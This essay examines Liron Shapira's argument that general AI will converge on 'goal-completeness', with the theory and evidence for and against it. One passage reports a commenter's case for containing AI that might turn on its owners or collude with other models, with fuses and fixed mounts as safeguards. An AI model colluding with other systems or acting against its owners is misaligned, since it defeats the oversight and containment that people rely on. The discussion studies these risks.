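# Liron Shapira's "goal-completeness" argument about general intelligence

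## The claim and the history of computing behind it

Goal-completeness is Liron Shapira's name for an ability he expects advanced AI systems to share, which is to take any goal as input and act so that the goal comes about. He set out the idea on 19 December 2023 in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of things a capable person can. Electronics firms once designed a separate circuit for each product, but later switched almost everywhere to a single kind of chip that can run any program. Shapira expects a similar shift in AI, which he calls convergence, from systems for particular tasks to systems that pursue whatever goal someone gives them.

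Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who has read LessWrong since 2007. At the time of the post, he ran Relationship Hero, a counseling startup. In a podcast interview from the same month, *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates*, he put his P(doom), his probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, at 50% by 2040. He started his own show, Doom Debates, in mid-2024. In a 2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he still put the probability at 50%, but by 2050.

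### Machines that run other machines

The analogy rests on an idea from the 1930s. Alan Turing wanted to show that no mechanical procedure could settle every question of a certain kind in logic, so he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. He based it on an imaginary device, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes as having an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. The device scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, its rules specify which symbol to print, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next.

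Such a machine can be tiny. One of the encyclopedia's examples needs only two working rules. In state 1, it prints 0, steps right and goes to state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, steps right and goes to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it prints 010101... forever. Another example adds two numbers. It represents each number by a row of 1s that is one longer than the number, so that zero also gets a mark. The sum 3 + 4 therefore starts as four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine replaces the 0 with a 1 and erases two of the other 1s, which leaves eight 1s, the representation of 7.

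Neither of these machines can do the other's job, but a universal Turing machine can do both, because a list of rules is a string of symbols and can go on a tape like any other data. To run the 0101 machine, the universal machine needs a tape that holds that machine's two rules in code, a note of its current state, and blank squares that stand in for its tape. The universal machine checks the note, which reads "state 1". It finds the rule for state 1, prints a 0 on the stand-in tape, shifts its place marker one square to the right and changes the note to "state 2". In the next round it prints a 1. After four rounds the stand-in tape reads 0101, just as if the small machine had run. If the adding machine's rules replace the 0101 machine's rules and the two rows of 1s go on the stand-in tape, the same universal machine adds 3 and 4 with its own rules unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of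 Philosophy's *Notes to Turing Machines* trace both the universal machine and the theory behind the mathematician John von Neumann's work on computers to this treatment of a program as data.

A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a universal Turing machine can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. No physical chip strictly meets the definition, so engineers use the term for chips that would meet it if their memory never ran out. Turing-completeness concerns which computations are possible, not how fast they run or what they cost, and both speed and cost matter for Shapira's history.

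### From programs to goals

Shapira calls an AI goal-complete if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that "effectively steer the future toward that goal". In the analogy to Turing's scheme, the goal corresponds to the program on the tape, and the goal-complete AI corresponds to the universal machine. A goal-complete AI can optimize toward any other AI's goal, just as a universal machine can run any other machine's computation.

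In Shapira's analogy, a chess engine, which steers toward checkmate, and a thermostat, which steers toward a set temperature, are like the small machine that prints 0101. A goal-complete AI could do the work of either if given the corresponding goal. The analogy is inexact, since a universal machine reproduces another machine's output exactly, while steering comes in degrees. Commenters on the post also disputed whether "arbitrary" and "effectively" can have a precise meaning together. Still, Shapira's idea is clear enough. He separates a general part, which someone builds once, from a specification that changes from job to job. He credits an earlier LessWrong post, "Steering systems", with part of the inspiration.

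Another LessWrong post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, also uses Turing-completeness as the first of its analogies for the view that a single principle underlies all general intelligence. Shapira adds the industrial history of computing, and with it a claim about what people will build.

### From Breakout to the toothbrush

Shapira begins by imagining someone in 1970 who explains that every video game has its own logic circuits. This is true at the time, but the speaker does not foresee that it will change. Shapira's main example from the period is Breakout, the 1976 arcade game in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Its circuit board computed the ball's motion, and even a complete understanding of that board would teach someone nothing about the games of 1996.

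Pac-Man is his middle case. As far as he knows, its rules are too simple to be Turing-complete, so the game was only partial evidence of the shift to general chips. But he argues that it was complicated enough for an observer who understood computation to guess, by the 1980s, that a general chip was already running it or soon would be.

Shapira distinguishes two later developments. The first is that sophisticated games now contain Turing-complete computation in their own rules, so a player can very slowly build a working copy of the 1993 shooter Doom inside one of them. The second is that general chips replaced dedicated circuits in nearly all products, including ones as simple as Breakout that didn't need a general chip. The analogy with AI depends far more on this second development. If the same thing happens with AI, companies will use goal-complete AI even for jobs that a narrow system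 could do.

As evidence, Shapira cites the microwave oven. He writes that it has a chip that can run any program, and an installed program that makes it count down the seconds, rather than a microwave-specific circuit design. He finds the same division between chip and program in an electric toothbrush and in the guidance computer that took Apollo astronauts to the Moon. He says a person who understood Turing-completeness could have predicted this half a century ago.

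Shapira explains why general-purpose computers replaced so many older tools by starting with how a designer describes a game to engineers. The designer specifies what information the game tracks, how that information determines the picture on the screen, and how each move by the player changes it. Any such description already describes a computation, whatever the game is about. Word processors and spreadsheets turned out to be describable in the same way, and later so did large parts of reading, watching films, shopping, driving and cooking. The older tools for all these things were clumsy ways of processing information, so a machine that processes information in general could replace them. Shapira argues that, similarly, today's tools are clumsy ways of steering the future toward outcomes people want, and that an AI that steers in general will replace them.

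The whole argument depends on that last step. The common element in computing is hard to deny, because the program for a microwave timer and the program for a game can be written in the same language and run on the same chip. A toothbrush, a legal contract and a cancer drug are also all "ways to steer the future", but that description is so general that an engineer can't yet tell from it what the shared component would be, though Shapira is betting that there is one.

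He draws some support from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* collects systems that turned out to be universal though nobody meant them to be. CSS, the language that web designers use to set fonts and colors, can run a simple pattern-generating rule that is Turing-complete, as long as someone keeps clicking the mouse. Since February 2026, the Chrome browser has apparently been able to do this without the clicks. PowerPoint animations, with similar help from a user, can implement a Turing machine, and so can the card game Magic: The Gathering. Gwern concludes that universality is difficult to avoid in any useful system of some complexity.

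That supports one half of Shapira's case. If full generality tends to appear by accident in computing, then perhaps it will in AI too, without any laboratory having to aim for it. It supports the other half much less, because nobody uses PowerPoint as a computer. The chips that displaced dedicated circuits were universal by design, and they succeeded on other merits. Gwern also describes a security risk that Shapira quotes only in passing. Attackers can exploit accidental universality to run their own programs in a system that should never have run any. For this reason, some researchers give up generality in exchange for guarantees. They deliberately design languages that are not Turing-complete, in which they can prove, for instance, that every program eventually stops.

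Shapira criticizes people who dismiss the dangers of AI by pointing to the limits of language models. Some say that these models are only a feed-forward architecture, in which signals pass through the network in one direction. Others say that the models can answer only questions that resemble their training data. He compares these critics to a visitor to an arcade in 1976 who objects that Breakout only computes simple linear motion, or that one can't play Doom inside it. Such objections may be correct about a particular system, but they don't help much in predicting where the field will end up. He regards GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, as one step along the way.

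The Breakout example is a fair warning against judging a technology by its early examples, but it can't show more than that. Breakout looks like an early point on a path to general chips because everyone now knows how the path continued. The dispute is about whether a given language model is at a comparable point, and a skeptic who thinks these models will level off can accept the whole account of Breakout.

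### The engineer's objection

The most substantial challenge to the history came from a commenter under the post, a computer engineer who had worked on everything from microcontrollers, the small cheap chips inside appliances, to AI accelerators. The engineer wrote that Shapira had tacitly assumed cheap and extremely reliable logic gates, which are the reason general chips became standard. A microcontroller in a microwave does a good deal of computing that a kitchen timer doesn't strictly require, but this is harmless because the extra steps all work. If gates failed more often, designers would use as few of them as possible. Designers worked with similarly few components before digital electronics, when an engineer could build a standard feedback controller out of three analog amplifiers.

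On this view, AI has no such foundation. It is already unreliable, and this will show up in prototypes and product tests, long before anyone ships millions of units. So engineers will not give AI control until it is measurably better, and when they do, they will plan for its failure. The engineer gave the example of a tankless water heater in which a microcontroller switches the heating element. Its designer didn't trust the chip to turn the element off every time, and added a thermal fuse that cuts the power if the chip fails. The engineer argued that one can treat an AI the same way, even one that might turn on its owners, as long as one can guarantee that another AI model won't collude with it. Without that guarantee, engineers can still use cruder measures, such as bolting a robot arm to a fixed mount and isolating its electronics, so that it can damage only what it can reach.

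Shapira replied that the move to general chips had barely reduced reliability. A microcontroller and a dedicated game board rely on the same electronic components, and the water heater would have needed its fuse even if a simpler circuit had controlled it. The general design is often more reliable, because a correct program is easier to write than a correct complex circuit, and software can monitor and repair itself. He supposed that Google's search engine would probably stay up if every employee took a week off while natural disasters closed several data centers. He expected a goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as the narrow AI it replaced.

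The engineer then said a general AI would be worse because it would have far more computing power than its task required and could carry thoughts forward over time. A common design for self-driving cars has neither feature. It evaluates the road frame by frame and passes along only a few structured facts, such as the estimated speed of other vehicles, so its memory has no room for anything resembling a plan. Engineers can find out why that kind of system fails, but if a system with a vast and opaque internal state crashes a bus, they can only retrain it.

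In the first of two concessions, Shapira agreed that reliability would have mattered if logic gates had been unreliable, and that an unreliable component specific to goal-complete AI would break the analogy. But he saw "no reason to expect such an unreliable component". He also rejected the picture of goal-complete AI as a bloated, opaque machine, because he expects it to end up as a compact program that runs on a laptop.

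Shapira's answer is in tension with his own estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe, since the engineer had observed early on that the whole case for AI being dangerous depends on goal-directed AI being unreliable. The two positions are consistent only if "reliable" has two meanings. A system might be very reliable at achieving its goal but unreliable in whether that goal is the one its builders wanted. A chip has no equivalent of this second failure, because it executes whatever program is installed, errors included. If some component specific to goal-complete AI could break the analogy, the obvious candidate is the step that gets the intended goal into the machine, which Shapira's replies about circuits and data centers don't address.

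The second concession was about cost. The engineer described products whose designers could have used a Raspberry Pi, a $5 computer that runs a full operating system, but chose a microcontroller because it was simpler, more reliable and $3 cheaper. Engineers would cut down a general AI in the same way, the engineer said, by distilling it into a smaller model, restricting its inputs and freezing its parameters. Shapira allowed that people will sometimes save money with something narrower, as Bitcoin miners do with chips that can only mine. He added that a goal-complete AI would often solve problems by designing special-purpose hardware. The engineer answered that the point was more about competent engineering than money. Nobody, the engineer said, should give a machine authority to steer a bus or approve expenses without some protection against betrayal.

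A microcontroller is itself a general chip with a program installed, so engineers trying to save money chose the smallest general chip that would do the job rather than return to single-purpose circuits like Breakout's. If AI follows that pattern, Shapira is right that the general design will spread everywhere, but most of the copies in use will be small and closely confined, which is not the future he is worried about.

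The dates in Shapira's own account support the engineer's view of what drove the change. Turing described the universal machine in 1936, and Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon with a programmable computer in 1969. Yet in 1976, Breakout still ran on a circuit board wired for that game alone. General-purpose computing was already possible, but it was presumably not yet worth the money in an arcade cabinet, let alone a toothbrush. Shapira's post gives no chip prices or failure rates for these years. Someone who understood Turing-completeness in 1970 could have worked out that one chip would be able to do every product's job. To predict that manufacturers would buy it, they would also have needed to forecast how cheap and reliable chips would become. Predicting goal-complete AI in every product requires similar forecasts of price and reliability for a general optimizer, and the history of the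 microchip doesn't provide them.

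## Can a system pursue any goal? The theory

Razied, a commenter on Shapira's post, made the more basic objection that goal-completeness makes little sense as a rigorous concept. Razied treated a goal as a function that scores every possible state of the world, and cited the No Free Lunch theorem from optimization theory. Under this theorem, every optimization method does equally well when averaged over all such functions, so a generator of random actions would match a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Most of these functions are pure noise, and the goals people care about are a tiny fraction of the total. In Razied's view, progress in AI consists of biasing systems toward that fraction.

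### Searching without knowing the goal

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a search through a finite set of options. The searcher picks an option, learns its value, picks another that it has not yet tried, and so on. It learns about the values only through these queries. A search method is any rule for choosing the next option from the results so far, and picking at random counts as one. For any two methods a and b, the theorem states that

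Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over every possible function f from options to values. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a, after m queries on function f, has seen the list of values d. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both methods.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, each worth either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. A searcher that wants a 1 and tries A first finds it immediately in four of the eight. B is worth 1 in two of the other four, so two queries are enough in six cases. C is worth 1 in one of the remaining two, so three queries are enough in seven. In the eighth case, every option is worth 0. A searcher that starts with C, or changes its order according to what it has seen, gets the same totals, because learning that one option is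 worth 0 gives no clue about the others.

Another commenter answered Razied by citing *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* by Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety. Byrnes describes a function made by secretly rolling a die once for each input, so that hearing the first few results doesn't help anyone guess the next. He argues that inventing technology or carrying out plans in the real world is nothing like this, and that an AI could print brilliant scientific papers every few minutes without violating the theorem. He refers readers to *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry on Arbital, a site that explains mathematics and AI alignment. The entry adds that the real universe is far more orderly than a typical possible one, and that an argument from the theorem against machine intelligence would also rule out the human brain.

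That reply is correct, but it supports Razied's point more than it may seem to. Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces all functions with equal probability. They add that structure in a problem does not by itself favor any particular method, because a method has to fit that particular structure. An AI that steers well in this universe must have picked up this universe's regularities through its design or training. Razied had said much the same about biasing models toward the goals people care about.

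### Knowing the goal

A stronger answer is that goal-complete AI faces a different problem. Wolpert and Macready's searcher can identify its target only by finding it, while Shapira's AI receives its goal as input. Suppose an agent has two actions and knows that the first always leads to outcome X and the second to outcome Y. A goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, so there are four possible goals: only X, only Y, either one, or neither. An agent that reads its goal and plans accordingly achieves the first three and fails only when neither outcome is acceptable. An agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time when the goal is only X or only Y, always when either will do, and never when neither will, so it achieves two of the four goals on average.

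The planner therefore beats random choice even when all goals count equally, which Razied had said was impossible. If the planner can't see its goal, its advantage disappears. An agent that always takes the first action succeeds for "only X" and "either", which is again two of the four goals.

The planner's advantage over random choice grows with more options. With ten actions that lead to ten different outcomes, there are 1,024 possible goals. The planner fails only for the goal that rejects all ten outcomes, while random choice still succeeds for half of the goals on average. Most of these goals accept and reject outcomes in no particular pattern, but the planner only has to find one acceptable outcome.

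Knowing the goal does not always make the best action easy to find, though. Wolpert and Macready point out that a function can be fully specified while its best points remain unknown. A delivery company may know every distance on its map without knowing the shortest route through all the stops. It still has to search, but it can use methods outside the theorem's scope, such as branch and bound, which discards every route that starts a certain way once that start is already too long. These methods work because a route's total length is built up from the lengths of its parts. Even a fully stated goal is useful to an optimizer mainly to the extent that it has structure. If the goal were a gigantic table of unrelated scores, an agent could do little better than read the entries one by one.

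Razied's objection still holds in another form. Razied argued that matching the rigor of Turing-completeness would require counting goals such as "atom 1 is at location x, atom 2 is at location y", and so on for every atom in the universe. Let N be the number of possible arrangements and k the number an agent could bring about. A planner with perfect knowledge succeeds for k of the N goals. A random agent ends up in a single arrangement, so it succeeds for one in N. The planner is k times better, but N is so large that both success rates are practically zero. Razied was wrong to say that a person trying their best would do no better than chance, but almost all such goals are out of reach for everyone.

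Shapira called this objection pedantic. He replied that most Turing machines print something like 10^100 nearly random digits, which no computer on Earth can do. But Turing-completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, and with those a universal machine would print all the digits. Even with unlimited time, an agent could not put every atom in the universe in a chosen place, partly because the agent is made of some of those atoms. "Arbitrary" therefore has to mean a restricted class of goals. In his replies, Shapira says that humans can represent any goal in a large domain, such as the physical universe, and can often find useful steps toward it. This suggests roughly which goals he means but doesn't define the limits of the class.

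### How effective is "effectively"?

Razied then considered an AI that takes random actions until it reaches one of its goal states. As long as no wrong move makes the goal permanently unreachable, the AI will get there eventually, whatever the goal. It seems to satisfy Shapira's definition, although nobody would call it intelligent. Razied concluded that the interesting part of the definition was the word "effectively", and that the ability to take any goal added little.

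Shapira agreed that an AI which steers very slowly or weakly is a "degenerate case of the concept". He compared it to a machine that lists every possible output tape, and asked whether that would count as a universal Turing machine. Another commenter objected that a computation has to halt with one correct output, while optimization has no single correct output. The comparison also fails for the simpler reason that the listing machine doesn't indicate which of its outputs is the right answer. Razied's AI recognizes when it has reached its goal and stops there, so it does what its user asked, although very late.

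Shapira mainly defended the term by arguing that it describes a real group of agents. He wrote that humans, natural selection and, probably within a few years, AI have both goal-completeness and a reasonable amount of optimization power, while other animals and narrow AI form a separate group. On this account, a boundary case like the random agent doesn't make the term useless, just as a few odd cases don't make the word "mammal" useless. Shapira traced the disagreement to whether optimization power is a coherent concept.

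The concept of optimization power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay on LessWrong, the site he founded. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and counts how many times one must halve the full set to reach that share. That count is the optimization power in bits. If only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good, the optimization power is 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. The second-best outcome of eight is worth 2 bits, since two in eight is a quarter. A random pick from a long list scores about 1.4 bits on average, through luck alone.

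By this measure, the random agent is weak whenever time is limited. If one plan in 1,024 works, a planner that knows which one needs a single attempt, while random attempts take 1,024 on average. But the measure depends on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each was without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong review of such proposals, therefore assumes a default probability for each outcome. A commenter there observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a taco in the desert represents more optimization. The commenter argued that working out the right defaults is most of the problem. Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review tries several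 repairs, finds a flaw in each, and ends without a satisfactory measure.

These difficulties don't make the concept useless, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody will be able to calculate exact values for most real problems. He also concedes something close to Razied's point when he writes that optimization is futile for anyone with maximally disordered preferences. A more serious problem for Shapira is that the measure scores success at only one goal. An AI might achieve 30 bits at chess and 1 bit at everything else. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, but giving that a single score requires some way to weight the domains.

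### Weighting every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a weighting. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, over and over, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They considered telling the agent its goal in words but thought this assumed too much, since even a dog or cat learns little from an explanation. An agent's score is

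Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in an environment, capped at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

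The weighting avoids the No Free Lunch theorem by giving little weight to complicated, patternless worlds. A random agent scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because chess is one complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. This fits Shapira's intuition about narrow AI quite well.

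Program length depends on the language, however, so K depends on which universal Turing machine is used as the reference machine. This choice matters little for the complexity of a string of symbols. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the intelligence score is not similarly protected from the choice of machine.

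Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one chosen policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. With a suitable reference machine, that environment gets almost all the weight. The policy can be anything a computer could follow, including doing nothing, and its score can then be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They regard such reference machines as unnatural, but no one had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's aim of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to set the weights.

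Any average over goals or environments needs weights, and mathematics alone does not determine a unique set. Shapira could choose weights that reflect what people are likely to ask an AI to do. Those weights would be enough for a forecast about products, but they would make goal-completeness relative to human interests, whereas Turing-completeness does not depend on what anyone wants to compute.

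### What Turing's theorem has that this lacks

Any two universal machines can compute the same things, but two goal-complete AIs might accept the same goals and differ greatly in how often they achieve them. Turing-completeness doesn't depend on speed. If goal-completeness didn't either, Razied's random agent would be goal-complete too. Goal-completeness therefore needs a standard of speed or success, and Shapira's post doesn't set one.

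*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supplying one. The paper's agent takes a goal and a history of events as input and outputs an action, much as in Shapira's definition. A goal can be to reach a certain state at once, at the next step or eventually, and goals can combine into sequences of up to n steps, or into a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the permitted failure rate. Failing at an impossible goal therefore doesn't count against the agent. An agent that acts at random does badly on long sequences. If each of ten steps has two possible actions and only one is right, its chance of success is 1/1,024 of the best agent's.

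Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that meets this standard must have learned a model of its world. One can recover the model by offering the agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues, since the choice reveals which it can more probably achieve. If an action has a probability P of leading to a given state, the error in the recovered estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

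If an event has a probability of one half and the agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. The result applies to finite worlds with fixed rules, where the agent can observe everything and can get from any state to any other. Real life often violates that last condition, because some changes, such as a house burning down, can't be undone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent can observe only in part.

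This work shows that one can define a graded version of goal-completeness precisely and prove something substantial about it. The theorem describes what a capable general agent must contain, but it does not imply that AI developers will build one or that a single design can match every specialist at its own goal. Shapira's forecast about AI still lacks the kind of guarantee that universality provides for general-purpose chips.

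Shapira counts natural selection among the goal-complete agents, although it takes no goal as input. It favors whatever reproduces and can't switch to another goal on request. A breeder can use selection to get cows that give more milk, but then the breeder supplies the goal. If natural selection qualifies, the term must cover any powerful optimizer that works in many settings, and the comparison with a machine that accepts programs no longer fits.

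Shapira also writes that goal-completeness "points to the same thing as what most people mean by 'AGI'". He predicts that AGI will inevitably converge to goal-completeness, but if the two terms mean the same thing, the prediction is true by definition. To test it, one would have to identify advanced AI in some other way, perhaps by the range of jobs it can do, and then check whether it can also pursue goals far outside that range.

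## What humans and AI systems show

Shapira's best example of a goal-complete system is a human being. He relied on it in October 2023, two months before his post, in a live Twitter debate with Quintin Pope, a PhD student at Oregon State University who studied language models and wrote about AI safety. Doom Debates released the recording in March 2026 as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. In the debate, Shapira called a goal-complete system a "goal-to-action mapper". Pope thought this was a poor model of intelligence. He expected superintelligent AI fairly soon, but he pictured a system that knows many useful things and combines them well.

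### Beavers and the moon

Shapira argued that beavers build dams because evolution adapted them to it gradually, over many generations. Natural selection never favored humans for their ability to travel in space. It worked on ordinary problems of survival, yet it produced a brain that people could later use to reach the moon. Shapira's explanation is that evolution had happened to produce a general goal-to-action mapper.

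Shapira also used the example to argue against Pope's habit of forecasting from how current AI systems work. If the two of them had surveyed the Earth a million years ago, he said, Pope would have observed that fish train on swimming and beavers on building dams, and would have asked why any species would ever travel to a place without air.

The moon landing shows that abilities can reach far past the tasks that natural selection rewarded. It is weaker evidence about how a single mind gets from a goal to a plan. In 1865, Jules Verne published a novel about a voyage to the moon, so people could state the goal clearly a century before anyone achieved it. Verne's travelers left Earth in a shell fired from a giant cannon, and the launch would have killed them. The Apollo program succeeded with some 400,000 workers, decades of rocket experiments and several rehearsal flights. For this goal, the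 goal-complete system may have been an industrial civilization with its libraries rather than any one brain.

### Knowledge that outlives its owner

Pope offered a rival explanation, arguing that a learner's abilities closely follow its training data. To write moving poetry, in his view, an AI needs either examples of poems labeled good or bad, or a way to try out poems and see which ones make people cry. He argued that a language model likewise learns patterns of reasoning from its data, and that the subjects it can reason about well depend on what that data covered.

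In an April 2023 essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope had offered an explanation of why humans got so far ahead of other animals. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those slowly. Humans use culture to pass on part of what they learn, so each generation starts with better training data than the one before.

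Pope estimates how large this effect could be. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope therefore thinks human progress could take off while brains were improving only gradually, once people began passing on more of what they learned. He also thinks people became competent in so many fields because science kept widening the range of things they could learn from, and he sees no need for a special change in the brain's design.

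This was his answer to the challenge about forecasting. A million years ago, he said, he would have noticed that beavers lose most of what they learn with each death, and he would have predicted much faster progress for any species that could keep that knowledge. In his view, AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners. He allowed that AI progress could speed up sharply for other reasons, for instance if AI systems took over AI research or searched for data that would teach them new skills.

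Critics on LessWrong thought the biological account was too simple. Many animals already pass on some learning, by imitation for example, so it would be odd if evolution had failed to exploit such a large gain. Some other change may have had to come first, perhaps language with an open-ended grammar. One critic also argued that AI wastes learning much as beavers do, since GPT-4 kept nothing a user taught it once a new conversation began. If developers find a way to keep such lessons, Pope's own theory seems to predict some kind of jump. He had argued, though, that even perfect reuse of the computing that went into earlier models would speed up progress much less than culture did for humans.

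The theory is also incomplete as a reply to Shapira, because culture explains where Apollo's engineers got their knowledge of orbits and fuels but not how they turned it into a plan for something nobody had done. A chimpanzee with access to the same library would not have managed that. Shapira expected Pope to credit the textbooks that people write for one another, and answered that humans had "reasoned into outer space". They disagree about how much reasoning can add to a given body of knowledge.

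### Einstein and the strawberry

Shapira and Pope tried to settle this with the example of Einstein's theory of special relativity. Pope said that Einstein began with a lot of relevant data, including a sense of what physical laws tend to look like and the principle that they should be the same for different observers. Shapira described the discovery as a hard search problem, in which Einstein insisted on a few constraints and looked for a mathematical model that satisfied them all. Shapira thought the necessary background would fit in a pamphlet, and that the pamphlet could lead to a long series of breakthroughs. Pope doubted that it would lead to nearly as many. He added that Einstein was about the most impressive example either of them could name, and that most economically valuable work requires much less of this ability.

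The physics gives each of them something. Einstein's theory of 1905 rests on two constraints. The laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and light travels at the same speed for all of them. It follows that a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light runs slow by a factor of

1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25.

Nobody had ever seen a clock do this, so a short argument had reached a conclusion well beyond the data. But the constraints summed up decades of work on electricity, magnetism and light, and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the same equations a year earlier, though he interpreted them differently.

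Shapira also proposed a test that no textbook covers, in which an AI is given a strawberry and has to make a second one that matches it cell for cell, though the molecules may differ. Pope said that an AI of 2028 probably couldn't do it, because humans and AI had little relevant data or theory to work from. He did not expect AI to leap ahead of the whole biotechnology industry, but he did expect it by then to work like the best programmer in every language at once, quickly and cheaply. His theory therefore predicts that AI will be strongest where data or feedback is plentiful. Shapira thinks a good enough reasoner would work out whatever it was missing.

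Shapira then asked whether a superhuman goal-to-action mapper exists anywhere among all possible algorithms. "Obviously it does," Pope replied. He agreed that some arrangement of bits on the drives of a modern data center would probably amount to one. But he didn't think current techniques could create it, or that it would be much more capable than the AI people are likely to build.

This concession rules out the idea that human intelligence is close to the maximum. It doesn't establish much else, because the same drives could hold every scientific paper that anyone will write in the next century, and knowing that doesn't help anyone find those papers. The important question is which algorithms training is likely to reach. Shapira thinks development will slide toward goal-to-action mappers once it comes near them, and Pope disagrees.

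Both conceded a little at the end. Shapira said he could now just about imagine AI advancing one step at a time without killing everyone. Pope agreed that his own argument was weakest on how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its training data.

### The record since GPT-4

In his post two months later, Shapira wrote that GPT-4 optimized more strongly and could handle a broader range of goals than any earlier system. He predicted that continued progress on both would end in goal-completeness. He had already described this trend to Pope, beginning with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games. Its successor, MuZero, learned without even being given the rules, and language models then took on questions about almost anything.

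Pope answered that games a program plays against itself are training data too, because the program learns to imitate its own successes. He also couldn't see how AI could progress without its range widening. Both men expected scores on broad benchmarks to rise, so a rise supports one man's view over the other's only if the benchmark includes goals that training did little to prepare the AI for.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to the commercial future that Shapira describes. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and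 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In testing before release, they also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

That is fast progress on both of Shapira's axes, and it supports his expectation that one system will take over work from many specialized ones. It is weaker evidence about how the system does the work. Architects and animators have produced plenty of examples for a system to learn from, so the score is also consistent with Pope's theory.

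ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for Pope, because its designers wanted to test unfamiliar situations. It consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the rules and even the aim of each game. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve every world, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

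A system that could only repeat practiced skills would have struggled on ARC-AGI-3, which supports Shapira's argument. The support is limited, though, because developers could have trained their models on similar games once the test was public. The player in ARC-AGI-3 also has to discover its goal, whereas a goal-complete AI is given one. The benchmark measures the ability to make sense of an unfamiliar environment, which a goal-complete AI would certainly need, but it doesn't test whether a system accepts any goal a user might choose.

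### Mathematics

The most dramatic results have come from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

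On 6 October alone, OpenAI released 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all of them came from a single AI agent with a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which an AI might find by trying many cases. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

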